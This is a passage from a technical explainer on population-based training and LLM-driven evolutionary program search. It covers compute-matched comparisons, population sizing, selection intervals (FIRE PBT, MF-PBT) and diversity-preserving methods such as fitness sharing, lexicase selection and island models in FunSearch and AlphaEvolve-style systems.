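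### Comparing at equal cost

Counting programs also ignores how much computing each one takes. When a language model improves an existing program, it has to read that program and often several others, whereas an independent attempt needs only the task description. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. One evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and one independent attempt used between 4,000 and 6,000. A comparison that gives both methods the same number of programs therefore gives evolution about six times the computing.

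Oved and colleagues then compared the methods at equal token cost, after checking the winning programs for exploits. On 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, evolution scored at most 5% higher than independent sampling, and on one of those 12 it scored slightly lower. On the other three, evolution won by 23% to 28%. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. They attribute the difference to the task, since on Heilbronn editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time.

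This is good evidence that some published margins were too generous to evolution, but weaker evidence that evolution adds little:

- The pool of independent attempts was small, so the comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary logs. Doubling the number of attempts at the end of that window improved sampling's score by at most 3.6%, while the evolutionary scores were still rising.
- With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 30% on average on the three systems tasks, and by 53% to 59% on data transfers.
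- A small percentage can be a large improvement. On circle packing, EvoX's lead over sampling was 4%, while running 40 EvoX searches instead of one raised its score by less than 1%.

The argument about compute doesn't apply to PBT. Copying weights takes little compute, so a member that copies another needs almost the same amount of compute to train as one that runs alone. Comparing equal numbers of members is therefore already close to fair.

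The language-model experiments by Xu and colleagues were of this kind, and the population had a higher average than the independent learners on all four benchmarks, two of reasoning and two of tool use. On the logic puzzles, where the figures are most detailed, sharing mainly helped the weakest learners. With tuned settings, the member with the lowest validation score reached 77.0% on the test puzzles, compared with 73.0% for its independent counterpart, while the best members scored almost the same. With poor settings, the corresponding scores for the lowest members were 75.8% and 26.7%.

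*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) found that populations can greatly improve performance in reinforcement learning even without tuning any hyperparameters, because copying lets the rest of the population benefit from the luck of the best runs.

Sharing therefore seems most useful when independent runs often fail, or when progress depends on a long series of improvements. If the settings are already good and only the best final model matters, independent runs may do just as well, and they preserve more strategies.

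### A sizing procedure

The following steps turn these results into a number. They assume that the designer can afford a few pilot runs.

1. **Set the training length before the population size.** Each member needs enough training for a slow but promising strategy to show its value. Dividing the total budget by the cost of one full-length member gives the most members available.

2. **Allow for rare good starts.** If a share q of starting members leads to a strategy worth keeping, a 95% chance of including at least one takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) members. This is 14 members for one start in five, 29 for one in ten and 59 for one in twenty.

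3. **Allow for noise.** Pilot runs give an estimate of σ, and the designer chooses the smallest difference d worth detecting. The sizing formula then gives a cautious number of members. If it is unaffordable, averaging more scores is cheaper than adding members as long as most of the noise comes from measurement.

4. **Check drift.** A short simulation of the copying rule with random scores shows how many selections pass before one family is left. That number should be several times the number of selections planned. If it isn't, the designer can overwrite fewer members at each selection, or select less often.

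5. **Spend any surplus on a second population.** Once the first four steps are satisfied, a separate population gives a second chance at a good strategy and a check on whether the first result was luck. One larger population is the better choice if pilot runs show scores still rising steeply with size.

6. **Compare with independent runs.** A few learners that never copy, at the same cost per member, show whether sharing helps on this task. The comparison should use fresh scores, and it should use the best member if only one model will go into use.

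Suppose the budget covers 64 full-length members, one start in ten is promising, and the designer wants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two settings. The second step requires 29 members, and the third requires 27 at a 10% chance of error. With 32 members, drift under the 2017 rule takes about 113 selections, well over the 25 in the run. The budget would therefore cover two populations of 32.

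Some budgets, such as those for language-model post-training, may allow far fewer members, perhaps only eight. That is fewer than PBT needed to be reliable on Atari. The designer can then copy members rarely and only when their scores differ widely, as Xu and colleagues did, or tune the settings first and run the eight learners independently.

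## Choosing how often to select during training

Population size and selection pressure determine how many selections a leader needs to take over the population. The *selection interval*, the amount of training between selections, determines how long the other members have to improve before the takeover. Program evolution has no such interval to choose, because nothing trains between its rounds.

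### Why an early score misleads

Even a score without noise or loopholes can come too early to show which member will be best at the end. In the example of the thirty-two walkers, suppose every machine improves steadily. After a share t of training, a walker covers 1.0 + 11t metres, a hopper 1.3 + 4.7t, and a toppler still 2.0. Walkers then overtake hoppers after 4.8% of training and topplers after 9.1%. If the bottom quarter copies the top quarter and the scores have no noise, the interval decides the outcome:

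| Selection interval | Fewest walkers at any point | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of training | 0, after the third selection | 32 topplers |
| 2% of training | 5, after the second selection | 32 walkers |
| 5% of training | 21, at the start | 32 walkers |

The walkers survive only if they overtake the hoppers before the third selection, which requires an interval of at least about 1.6% of training. Real learners improve less evenly, so the exact figure matters little, but a small change in the interval can determine which strategy fills the population.

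An early score can also favour the wrong hyperparameters, especially a learning rate that is too low. At a high rate, the weights keep jumping around in directions where the loss curves steeply, which raises the loss. Lowering the rate reduces the jumping almost immediately. It also slows progress in directions where the loss curves gently, but the effect of this on the loss appears only later. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) analyses this bias on a bowl-shaped loss with noisy gradients.

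A two-direction version of their model shows how it works. In a direction with curvature h, one training step at learning rate α multiplies the expected squared distance from the optimum by (1 − αh)², and noise of variance σ² adds α²h²σ². The direction's share of the loss is h/2 times the squared distance. Let the steep direction have h = 1 and the gentle one h = 0.01, both with σ² = 1. Two identical learners have trained at a rate of 0.5 until the steep direction settled, and both are still ten units from the optimum in the gentle direction. One now cuts its rate to 0.05, while the other stays at 0.5. The table gives each learner's loss above the lowest possible value.

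| Steps since the cut | Rate stays at 0.5 | Rate cut to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 0.576 | 0.523 |
| 50 | 0.470 | 0.489 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.234 | 0.422 |

The learner with the lower learning rate leads for the first 42 steps, so selection every 20 steps would copy it and discard the other. By step 200, the lower-rate learner has almost twice the loss of the higher-rate one. Of these options, keeping the high rate for 180 steps and cutting it for the last 20 gives the lowest loss, 0.113.

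Wu and colleagues compared three schedules over 250 training steps on a version with 1,000 directions. The final loss was 4.25 for a schedule optimised for that loss, 42.19 for the best fixed settings, and 63.86 for a schedule that optimised only the next step each time. Looking one step ahead was therefore worse than never changing the settings. The bias disappeared when the slopes had no noise or when all directions curved equally, so larger training batches, which reduce the noise, should weaken it.

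Some improved versions of PBT keep the same short horizon. PB2 replaces random changes to the settings with a statistical model of which settings work best. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020), which introduced PB2, treats maximising final performance as equivalent to maximising the gain in each interval. Final performance is the sum of these gains, but each gain depends on the weights left by the previous interval, so taking the largest gain now can reduce later ones. In the table, cutting the rate gives the larger gain over the first 20 steps and smaller gains after that.

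### Scoring the rate of improvement: FIRE PBT

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, showed the effect in networks trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They used populations of 50 and selected every 2,400 training steps, or about two passes through the images. PBT cut the learning rate from the start, whereas a well-known hand-tuned schedule keeps it high until the 30th pass and then cuts it tenfold.

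To test the schedules separately from the weights, they trained networks from scratch with the schedule each method had found. Networks trained with PBT's schedules averaged 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule. The mutation factors were 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 and 2, which multiply to 1, so the early fall came from selection rather than a downward bias in mutation.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. One group runs ordinary PBT and selects on current accuracy. Every other group selects on how fast its members' weights would improve under the settings of the group below it. The procedure for measuring this is:

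1. An extra learner, called an evaluator, copies a member's weights but takes its settings from the best member of the group below.
2. The evaluator trains from there and records its accuracy as it goes.
3. The algorithm compares this curve with those of the other evaluators in the same group. It lines up each pair of curves at the point where they had the same accuracy and finds which one climbs higher over an equal number of steps.
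4. The member's fitness is the sum of these differences.
5. If the evaluator is clearly improving faster than the member whose settings it borrowed, that member takes over the evaluator's weights.

Under this rule, a network with a high learning rate can win despite a poor current score, because the evaluator tests what happens when the rate drops. In the two-direction example, the rule would favour the learner that had stayed at 0.5, since it has less distance left to cover in the gentle direction.

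FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5%, matching the hand-tuned schedule. The 50-learner version had four groups of eight and 18 evaluators, so more than a third of the computing went to evaluation. With 22 learners, it reached 76.0%. On two simulated robots, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final scores than PBT and random search, with three runs per method.

The method assumes that if two networks have similar performance and settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* calls this a strong assumption. It could fail when strategies have different performance limits. For example, a policy that hops might improve from two metres to five faster than one that walks, but never get past six.

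### Multiple-Frequencies PBT: 50 million steps and one billion

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* studies the interval between selections. Its experiments used five tasks in the physics simulator Brax, in each of which a simulated body learns to move. Each population had 32 agents. After every million steps of simulated experience, the bottom quarter copied the top quarter. PBT tuned the learning rate and a second setting that rewards random actions. The baseline was random search, in which 32 agents keep their random starting settings and never copy one another. The table shows the interquartile mean over seven repeats, which leaves out the highest and lowest results.

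| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search or within 1% of it on every task except Humanoid. After a billion steps, it was behind on every task except Hopper. On Walker2D, PBT gained only 48 points over the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. Noise is an unlikely explanation because each score was the average of 512 episodes. The short interval between selections is a more likely one, since at this selection pressure a clear leader takes over a population of 32 in six selections, which here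 means six million steps, or 0.6% of the long run.

The paper describes two ways frequent selection fails. One is *hyperparameter collapse*, in which the population's settings move to values that bring quick gains but prevent later ones. An agent with a low learning rate refines its current strategy and so outscores agents that are still exploring. Its copies start from the low rate, and the next selection favours an even lower one. In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. The paper attributes such failures to local optima, like running on one leg, where an agent that tries to leave loses a lot of reward at first.

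*Diversity collapse* can happen even when the settings never change. In one test, every agent had the same fixed settings and PBT copied only weights, yet it could still fall behind 32 agents that never copied. Hyperparameter collapse is impossible in this test, so copying must have caused the loss. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, PBT beat the independent agents when the settings were fixed but scored lower once it also tuned them, which points to hyperparameter collapse there. This comparison is less clean because the fixed settings were Brax's recommended ones, while the tuned runs started from random settings.

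### How groups with different intervals work together

The proposed algorithm, MF-PBT, divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight that select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. At each selection, a group ranks its agents:

- The top two stay as they are and act as parents.
- The next two also stay as they are.
- The two after that are open to migration. The algorithm compares them with the best agents in the other groups and replaces any that score lower.
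- The bottom two copy the top two and mutate the copied settings.

An agent that migrates from a slower group to a faster one keeps both its weights and its settings, because a higher score in a slower group suggests that the faster one has been greedy. An agent that migrates from a faster group to a slower one keeps only its weights and takes the settings of the slower group's best member, so a learning rate that has fallen too early cannot spread into the slower groups.

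Without migration, copies of the best member would fill a group of eight after four selections, which takes four million steps in the fastest group and 200 million in the slowest. Migration preserves a variety of settings better than a variety of strategies, because weights from a fast group can still enter a slow one and be copied there.

After a billion steps, MF-PBT scored highest on all five tasks. It scored 23,793 on Humanoid, 34% above random search, and 9,545 on Walker2D, 36% above. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it beat random search by 6% to 7%. On Hopper, it beat PBT, the next best method, by 12%. It also led at 50 million steps, although by less, so the slower groups did not hurt its early performance. In a Humanoid run of three billion steps, the best agent's learning rate rose briefly and then fell. The decline was slow while the agent's ancestors were in the slower groups, and the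 final steep cuts happened in fast groups.

The team also tested the parts of the design separately:

- **One interval at a time.** Four ordinary PBT runs, each with 32 agents, used the four intervals. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, and most of the slower runs beat random search. MF-PBT finished level with or ahead of each of them and usually learned faster.
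- **Migration.** MF-PBT did worse when settings always moved with the weights, and also when the groups did not exchange agents at all.
- **Spread of intervals.** Intervals of 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps did slightly better on Hopper and Walker2D but much worse on Humanoid.
- **Population size.** With 80 agents, PBT improved greatly on Hopper, but this was not enough on Walker2D. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32.
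- **Restoring earlier agents.** Putting the 16 best agents so far back into the population every 50 selections helped PBT on Hopper, where some runs had suddenly lost their skill. On Humanoid, those 16 agents soon all shared the same local optimum.

The runs with one interval each are the strongest evidence that the interval matters, because nothing else differed between them. The evidence that MF-PBT is the best remedy is more limited. The team did not compare it with FIRE PBT, which has no public code and lacks some details needed to reproduce it. They did compare it with PB2, which also fell behind random search in the long run, but PB2 was designed for smaller populations. The main tasks are all simulated locomotion with two tuned settings, so the results may not carry over to image or language models. The team always overwrote a quarter of the agents and did not test overwriting fewer,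 which would also let agents live longer.

### What the two-time-scale model predicts

The model by Borghi and colleagues describes the opposite extreme, in which training between selections is so long that the weights settle. For any settings h, continued noisy training then leads to a stable distribution of weights, μ(θ|h), where θ stands for the weights. If F is the fitness, selection acts on the settings as if their score were

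F̄(h) = log ∫ e^F(θ,h) μ(θ|h) dθ

They call this the *effective fitness*. It averages the scores of all the weights the settings tend to produce, counting high scores more heavily. Lucky moments in a member's training and the weights that member copied no longer matter, because training has erased their influence.

The researchers tested this on a simple quadratic problem with a population of 100,000 and 20, 50 or 100 training steps between selections. The distribution of settings came closer to the prediction with more steps. They also trained 500 small networks to balance a pole on a cart and scored each by its average reward over its last few episodes. Averaging over more episodes gave steadier scores and faster progress. This suggests averaging several evaluations from the end of each interval, as long as they all come after the last change of settings.

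The prediction does not mean that the longest interval is best. In the two-direction example, the settled loss is 0.013 at the low learning rate and 0.167 at the high one, so the effective fitness favours the low rate. But the high rate has the lower loss from 43 to about 1,180 steps, so selection favours it at intervals in that range and favours the low rate at shorter or longer ones. The model describes only the longer intervals, which a learner with a budget of 200 steps never reaches.

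The model also leaves out diversity collapse. If training always settles to the same distribution, no strategy is permanently lost, because any member can reach it again. Real networks can stay in one local optimum for a whole run, as PBT's agents did on Humanoid. Borghi and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach a stable state and that several equally good optima would complicate the long-run behaviour.

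### Setting the interval

The interval is easiest to choose as a share of the whole run. The million-step interval that failed on four of the five Brax tasks was 0.1% of the billion-step run. The best single interval was 2.5% on HalfCheetah and 5%, the longest tried, on Humanoid. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, tried 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% with populations of eight. The best intervals were 10% or 33.3% on Humanoid and 1% or 3.3% on Hopper, so no single share suits every task.

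With about 32 members and no other information, selecting every 2% to 5% of training is a reasonable start. An interval of 5% allows 19 useful selections, about three times as many as it takes for one member's descendants to fill the population. It also allows few mutations, so each one should change a hyperparameter by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

A pilot run can improve on this guess. The designer saves a learner partway through training, then continues several copies at the current learning rate and several at half that rate, so that luck averages out. If the halved rate leads at first and then falls behind, the interval between selections should be longer than the time it takes to fall behind. If the ranking of the two rates is still changing when the pilot ends, it is safer to give the learning rate a fixed schedule and let PBT tune only the other settings.

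Populations of 32 or more can be split into groups that select at different intervals, as in MF-PBT. Smaller populations do not split well. In the tests with eight members, FIRE PBT did worst of the six PBT methods, probably because its groups were too small. For small populations, Chebykin and colleagues propose starting with an interval of 1% of training and doubling it whenever progress stalls. They count progress as stalled when the best score stops rising, or rises by less than one standard deviation of the run's scores over a set number of selections.

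Each time the interval between selections doubles, the algorithm restarts the population. Half the members start from copies of good weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size with noise added, and the other half start from random weights. In tests that changed one part at a time, keeping the interval constant reduced performance substantially, as did copying the weights exactly.

On eight image and robot tasks, each repeated eight times, this method beat four of the five earlier PBT variants, even when those used the best of the four intervals for each task. The fifth variant, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher with its best interval, but the difference could be due to chance, and finding that interval took four times as much compute.

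Whichever rule the designer uses to choose the interval, the independent runs that test whether sharing helps can also reveal that the interval is too short, provided they train for as long as the population does. On Walker2D, a comparison that stopped at 50 million steps would have shown PBT 16% ahead of random search, but PBT finished 45% behind.

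## Keeping separate groups and limiting copies

A longer selection interval gives every member more time, including members that will never do well. The designer can also keep selecting on the score but limit how many places in the population one lineage can take, either by lowering a strategy's score as its copies multiply or by letting its copies overwrite only certain members.

### Late bloomers at Waymo

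Waymo, a self-driving car company, worked with DeepMind to train a network that draws boxes around the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists that the cars' sensors detect. The network had to keep its recall, the share of real pedestrians it found, above 99% while producing fewer false positives (Chen, 2019, *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*). Members of the PBT population competed every 15 minutes on examples kept out of training, and the team checked the final result on a third set used for neither training nor competition.

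Because PBT selects on current scores, networks that would have improved later were eliminated too early. The team noted that a larger population makes their survival more likely. It also divided the population into "niches", so that each network competed only with others in its own group, and gave an advantage to networks that differed from the rest.

PBT reduced false positives by 24% compared with the hand-tuned network and used half as much computation as a random parallel search. Chen reports no run without the niches or the bonus for being different, so the 24% is evidence for PBT as a whole, and we can't tell how much either change contributed.

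### Fitness sharing

The bonus for being different is a form of *fitness sharing*, which Goldberg and Richardson introduced in 1987. It divides each member's score by a count of the members that resemble it:

shared score of i = f(i) / Σ sh(d(i, j))

Here f(i) is the ordinary score and d(i, j) is the distance between members i and j. In the simplest version, sh(d) = 1 − d/r for distances below a chosen radius r, and 0 otherwise. The sum includes the member itself, which counts as 1, so a member with no others within distance r keeps its full score.

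Suppose A and B both score 10 and are 0.2 apart, while C scores 6 and is far from both. With a radius of 0.5, A and B each add 0.6 to the other's sum, so their shared scores are 10 / 1.6, or 6.25. C's score stays at 6. If a third near-copy joins A and B at the same distance from each, their shared scores fall to 10 / 2.2, or about 4.5, and C moves ahead.

In the example of the thirty-two walkers, suppose machines with the same gait are at distance zero and machines with different gaits are further apart than the radius. The shared scores are then equal when the number of machines with each gait is proportional to that gait's score. Scores of 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 metres give about 7 walkers, 10 hoppers and 15 topplers. After full training, when the scores are 12, 6 and 2 metres, the balance moves to about 19 walkers, 10 hoppers and 3 topplers, so the topplers neither fill the population nor disappear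 from it.

Truncation selection can overshoot this balance, because machines with the same gait have the same shared score and so rise or fall together. If the bottom quarter copies the top quarter, with no noise or training, the number of walkers goes 21, 13, 19, 11, 3, 6, 9, 1. Recalculating the shared scores after each copy removes most of these swings.

Comparing every pair takes little compute, since 32 members form only 496 pairs. Choosing a distance measure is harder, because distances between network weights may make every member look unique. The radius also matters, because a very large one penalises all members about equally.

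Sharing, like fitness-proportionate selection, also depends on where the score scale has its zero. If the designer measures from a line 100 metres further back, the population balances at about 11 machines of each gait, and the score hardly affects the split. A gamed solution that comes in many different-looking forms can also take up many places, because each form counts as a separate niche.

*Implicit fitness sharing* needs no distance measure when the score is a sum over separate tests. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* describes it as dividing each member's result on a test by the total of all members' results on that test. Suppose nine of ten programs pass tests A and B, and the tenth passes only test C. Each of the nine has a raw score of 2 but a shared score of 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22, while the tenth has a shared score of 1. Rarely passed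 tests therefore carry more weight, including any test that only a cheating program passes.

### Crowding

*Crowding*, from De Jong's 1975 dissertation, changes which member a copy overwrites and leaves the scores unchanged. Selection picks a parent as usual. The algorithm then draws a few members at random, and the new copy replaces the one it resembles most. The only parameters are the distance measure and the number of members drawn, which is also the number of comparisons each copy needs.

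When the draw contains no member like the copy, the copy overwrites a different strategy. With draws of three from the thirty-two machines, a copied hopper replaces a machine with another gait 32% of the time (the chance that all three are non-hoppers, (22/32)³). A copy of the lone toppler does so 91% of the time. Small draws therefore give little protection against a strategy while it is still rare, which is when protection would help most.

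If the draw covers the whole population, every copy replaces a member with the same gait, so the population stays at 21 walkers, 10 hoppers and one toppler for the whole run, however well each gait does. This protects the walkers, but it would also protect a hopeless strategy, which would use just as much training.

### Fitness uniform selection

*Fitness uniform selection* uses differences in score as a rough measure of how different two members are. Hutter proposed it in 2002 in *Fitness Uniform Selection to Preserve Genetic Diversity*. The algorithm draws a random number between the lowest and highest scores in the population and copies the member whose score is nearest to it. When the population is full, it deletes members from the most crowded score levels. It has no parameter like tournament size to set.

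In the thirty-two walkers example, the draw falls between 1.0 and 2.0 metres. It lands nearest the walkers 15% of the time, nearest the hoppers 50% and nearest the toppler 35%. If deletions are random, the population settles at about 5 walkers, 16 hoppers and 11 topplers. No gait takes over, so takeover time does not apply. According to Hutter, the goal is a single excellent member, so the rest of the population need not be excellent.

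Hutter's example of a problem that suits fitness uniform selection is a square crossed by two narrow strips of width δ. Points outside the strips score 3, points in only one strip score 1 or 2, and points where the strips cross score 4. Ordinary selection discards the low-scoring points that lead to the crossing. Hutter calculates that ordinary selection needs about 1/δ² tries, the same as random search, while fitness uniform selection needs between 4/δ and 5/δ. For strips 0.01 wide, ordinary selection needs about 10,000 tries and fitness uniform selection needs 400 to 500.

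Legg and colleagues compared the method with tournament selection at sizes 2, 5 and 15, using populations of 1,000 or more, and repeated most tests 20 or 30 times.

| Problem | Fitness uniform selection compared with tournaments |
|---|---|
| Crossed strips | Much faster; tournaments of 5 took about 20 times as long as random search |
| Random functions of four variables | Typically 10 times faster than tournaments of 2, level with 5 |
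| Shortest tour of 20 cities, random distances | Better than 2 and 15, very close to 5 |
| Shortest tour of real cities in the Sahara | Better than 2, level with 5 and 15 at the end |
| Set covering (cheapest set of columns that covers every row) | Too slow on one problem, stuck far from the optimum on an easy one |
| Satisfying logical formulas | Slightly worse |
| Graph colouring | Slightly worse |

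On the travelling-salesman problems, fitness uniform selection came close to the best tournament size without any tuning, which is useful when the right selection strength is unknown. It did worse than tournament selection on some of the problems where strong selection was safe, and Legg and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose 10,000 members score between 50 and 70, and one scores 73. The method draws one of the 24 score levels at random and picks the member with the closest score. Draws of 72 and 73 both pick the top member, so it is the parent 8.3% of the time. With tournaments of 15, it would be the parent 0.15% of the time.

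The search therefore quickly concentrates on the first outlier and fills the top levels with its relatives. On the logical formulas, diversity stayed high in the population as a whole but fell quickly in the best tenth, where it was usually lower than with tournament selection. Once members had spread over all the levels, selection became too weak for further progress.

This weakness is serious when the score is a proxy. If a simulator bug credited one machine with 100 metres while the rest stayed between 1 and 2, fitness uniform selection would choose that machine as the parent for about half of all copies. With tournaments of two, it would get two copies out of 32 in the first round. However, fitness uniform selection would still stop it from filling the population, while tournaments would let it do so.

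### Lexicase selection

*Lexicase selection* uses each test's result separately. To choose a parent, the algorithm shuffles the tests and keeps only the members with the best result on the first one. From those it keeps the best on the second, and so on until one member remains. If several remain after the last test, it picks one at random. It reshuffles the tests for each parent, so a member that does very well on a few tests can be chosen when those tests come early.

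Suppose 31 programs pass the first 19 of 20 tests, and one program passes only the twentieth. If tournaments compared average scores, this specialist would lose to any other program. Under lexicase selection, it is the parent whenever the twentieth test comes first, which happens 5% of the time, so it gets an expected 1.6 copies out of 32.

Its family does not grow beyond that, because its members share the same 5% of selections however many there are. In a population of 32, the family has a 19% chance of leaving no copies in each round, so it lasts about five rounds on average. In a population of 100, the chance is 0.6%, and the family would last about 170 rounds. Lexicase selection therefore works better for program evolution, where populations can be large, than for a typical PBT run.

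According to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling*, the number of comparisons is at most the population size times the number of tests, and usually far lower if the population is diverse. Running the tests generally takes most of the computing. Using a random subset of tests in each round can save some of this computing, and it significantly improved success, including with tournaments and fitness-proportionate selection. Choosing a subset of tests that different members pass helped further, but only with lexicase selection or implicit fitness sharing.

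The method needs tests that measure different things, and it works less well when results are continuous. If every member scores slightly differently on each test, the first test leaves a single winner, and chance differences on that test can decide the parent. A faulty test is also a problem, because a program that exploits it becomes a parent whenever that test comes first.

### Islands and how fast a strategy crosses them

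An *island model* divides the population into groups, or islands, that select separately and occasionally exchange members through migration. Its main parameters are the number of islands, the interval between migrations, the number of migrants and which islands exchange members. Copying members between islands takes almost no compute.

The time a leading strategy needs to fill every island is roughly

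H × M + τ

where M is the number of selections between migrations, H is the number of migrations needed to reach the furthest island, and τ is the takeover time within one island. This assumes that the leader appears just after a migration, that each island sends its best member, and that the migrant replaces the worst member of the island it joins.

If 32 members are split into four islands of eight, and the bottom quarter of each island copies the top quarter at each selection, a leader fills its island in four selections, going from one copy to 2, 4, 6 and then 8. In a single population of 32, a leader needs six selections to fill the whole population.

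| Selections between migrations | Every island sends to all others (H = 1) | Ring, both directions (H = 2) | Ring, one direction (H = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| 10 | 14 | 24 | 34 |
| 25 | 29 | 54 | 79 |

Migration after every selection removes the benefit of islands. With longer intervals, most of the time the best member takes to spread across the islands is spent waiting for the next migration, so the interval and the choice of which islands exchange members matter far more than the number of migrants. Sending two copies of the best member instead of one saves a single selection, because it then starts with two copies on each new island.

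The number of migrants matters more if the algorithm picks them at random and migration is frequent. After two selections, copies of the leader make up half of its island, so one random migrant has a one-half chance of carrying the leader's strategy, and the chance that at least one of two migrants carries it is about three quarters. After four selections, every migrant carries it.

Islands protect a slow strategy only from members on other islands. If the thirty-two members are divided at random, an island with five walkers and three hoppers loses its walkers in three selections, about as fast as the undivided population does. Walkers are safe only on an island with no hoppers or topplers. The chance of that is 1.9% for an island of eight and 17% for an island of four, so four islands of eight would include fewer than 0.1 all-walker islands on average, and eight islands of four would include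 1.3. However, very small islands quickly lose variants to drift.

Even an island of only walkers needs time before migration begins. In the earlier calculation, walkers overtake topplers after 9.1% of training, so if selection happens every 1% of training, migration should wait at least ten selections. Groups that select less often than others, as in the asymmetric migration of MF-PBT, can protect late starters even when the groups are mixed.

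### FunSearch: resetting the worst islands

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to evolve a short function inside a fixed program. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe its islands. Each one starts with a copy of the same initial program. At every step the system picks an island at random, shows the language model two programs from it, and stores the new program on the same island. Every four hours, it:

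1. ranks the islands by their best program;
2. deletes every program on the worse half;
3. restarts each emptied island with the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to small parallel experiments. Some islands get stuck, and resets free their computing time for new attempts that start from better programs. Resets also spread strategies between islands. If one program's descendants stay ahead, the number of islands they occupy doubles on average with each reset, reaching 16 after four resets, or 16 hours. A slow-starting island has only four hours to reach the better half and avoid a reset.

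Within an island, FunSearch groups programs by their *signature*, the list of their scores on each test input. It first picks a group, favouring high scores, and then a program from that group, favouring short ones. A hundred programs with identical signatures therefore compete as one group. Romera-Paredes and colleagues relate this to lexicase and fitness uniform selection, although FunSearch still favours high-scoring groups. This preference strengthens as an island accumulates programs and periodically returns to its weakest level.

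The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points with no three on a line. FunSearch, which uses islands, found a record set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Only four of 140 runs found it, so islands did not remove the need for repeated runs on this problem. On an easier related problem, 60% of runs found the best possible result.

### AlphaEvolve and the systems modelled on it

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, evolves whole files of code. According to Google DeepMind, it needs thousands of language-model samples where FunSearch used millions, and it can optimise several scores at once. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers mention island models and MAP-Elites, an archive that sorts programs by their features, but give no further details. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, puts each new program on its parent's island, where it competes only with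 a program that has similar features.

Later systems differ mainly in their migration rules:

- *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands by default and sends each island's best program to its neighbours every 25 iterations. If the islands form a ring and migrate in both directions, a leading program can reach all of them within 50 iterations.
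- *RankEvolve* (2026) moves a top fraction of each island to adjacent islands but excludes programs that have already migrated.
- Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, let a program migrate only once and never let an island's best program leave, in order to prevent premature convergence.
- *AgenticEvolve* (2026) shows the language model the top programs from neighbouring islands as candidates for migration.

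The limits on repeat migration slow the spread of a single program but not of its descendants, because a slightly edited copy counts as a new program and can migrate too. Similarly, keeping the best program in its own group doesn't stop near-copies from spreading if the second-best program is one. Assumpção and colleagues found that CodeEvolve beat OpenEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with the same budget. They attribute its results to how its parts work together, so the comparison is not evidence for the migration rules alone.

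Islands can also converge without migration, because they usually share a language model and a score, and often a starting program. Gurkan and colleagues found that a model left to mutate programs repeatedly may keep returning to a few structures, and this could happen on every island. Separate islands can also find the same loophole in the score, though migration makes it much more likely to reach all of them. If each of five islands independently has a 50% chance of finding a loophole, all five find it in about 3% of runs. With migration, one island's discovery is enough to spread it to the rest, and at least one island finds it in about 97% of runs.

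The best available evidence on stalled searches comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which does not isolate the effect of islands. It covers 121 runs of 100 steps each with four systems, including OpenEvolve. About 30% of the lines of code added during the search were identical to lines deleted earlier. The typical final program was only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most steps went into branches that contributed nothing to the result. Much of the apparent activity in a run is therefore repetition, which separate islands would not prevent.

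### Selecting on several scores at once

When one score cannot capture the goal, a designer can select members using several. One member *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The members that no other member dominates form a front of trade-offs, such as the most accurate model at each level of fairness.

Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, applied this idea to PBT by changing only how it ranks members. Their method, MO-PBT, puts the undominated members in the first front, those undominated among the rest in the second, and so on until every member has a place. Within a front, it ranks the member with the highest value on one score first, then repeatedly takes the member furthest from those already ranked, so near-copies rank low. The bottom quarter then copies from the top quarter as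 usual.

Suppose the designer of the thirty-two machines also scores how long each one stays upright, which is ten seconds for walkers, six for hoppers and one second for the toppler. No gait dominates another, because the gaits that travel further at this stage fall sooner. The ranking puts the toppler first, then a walker, then a hopper, so all three gaits are among the parents.

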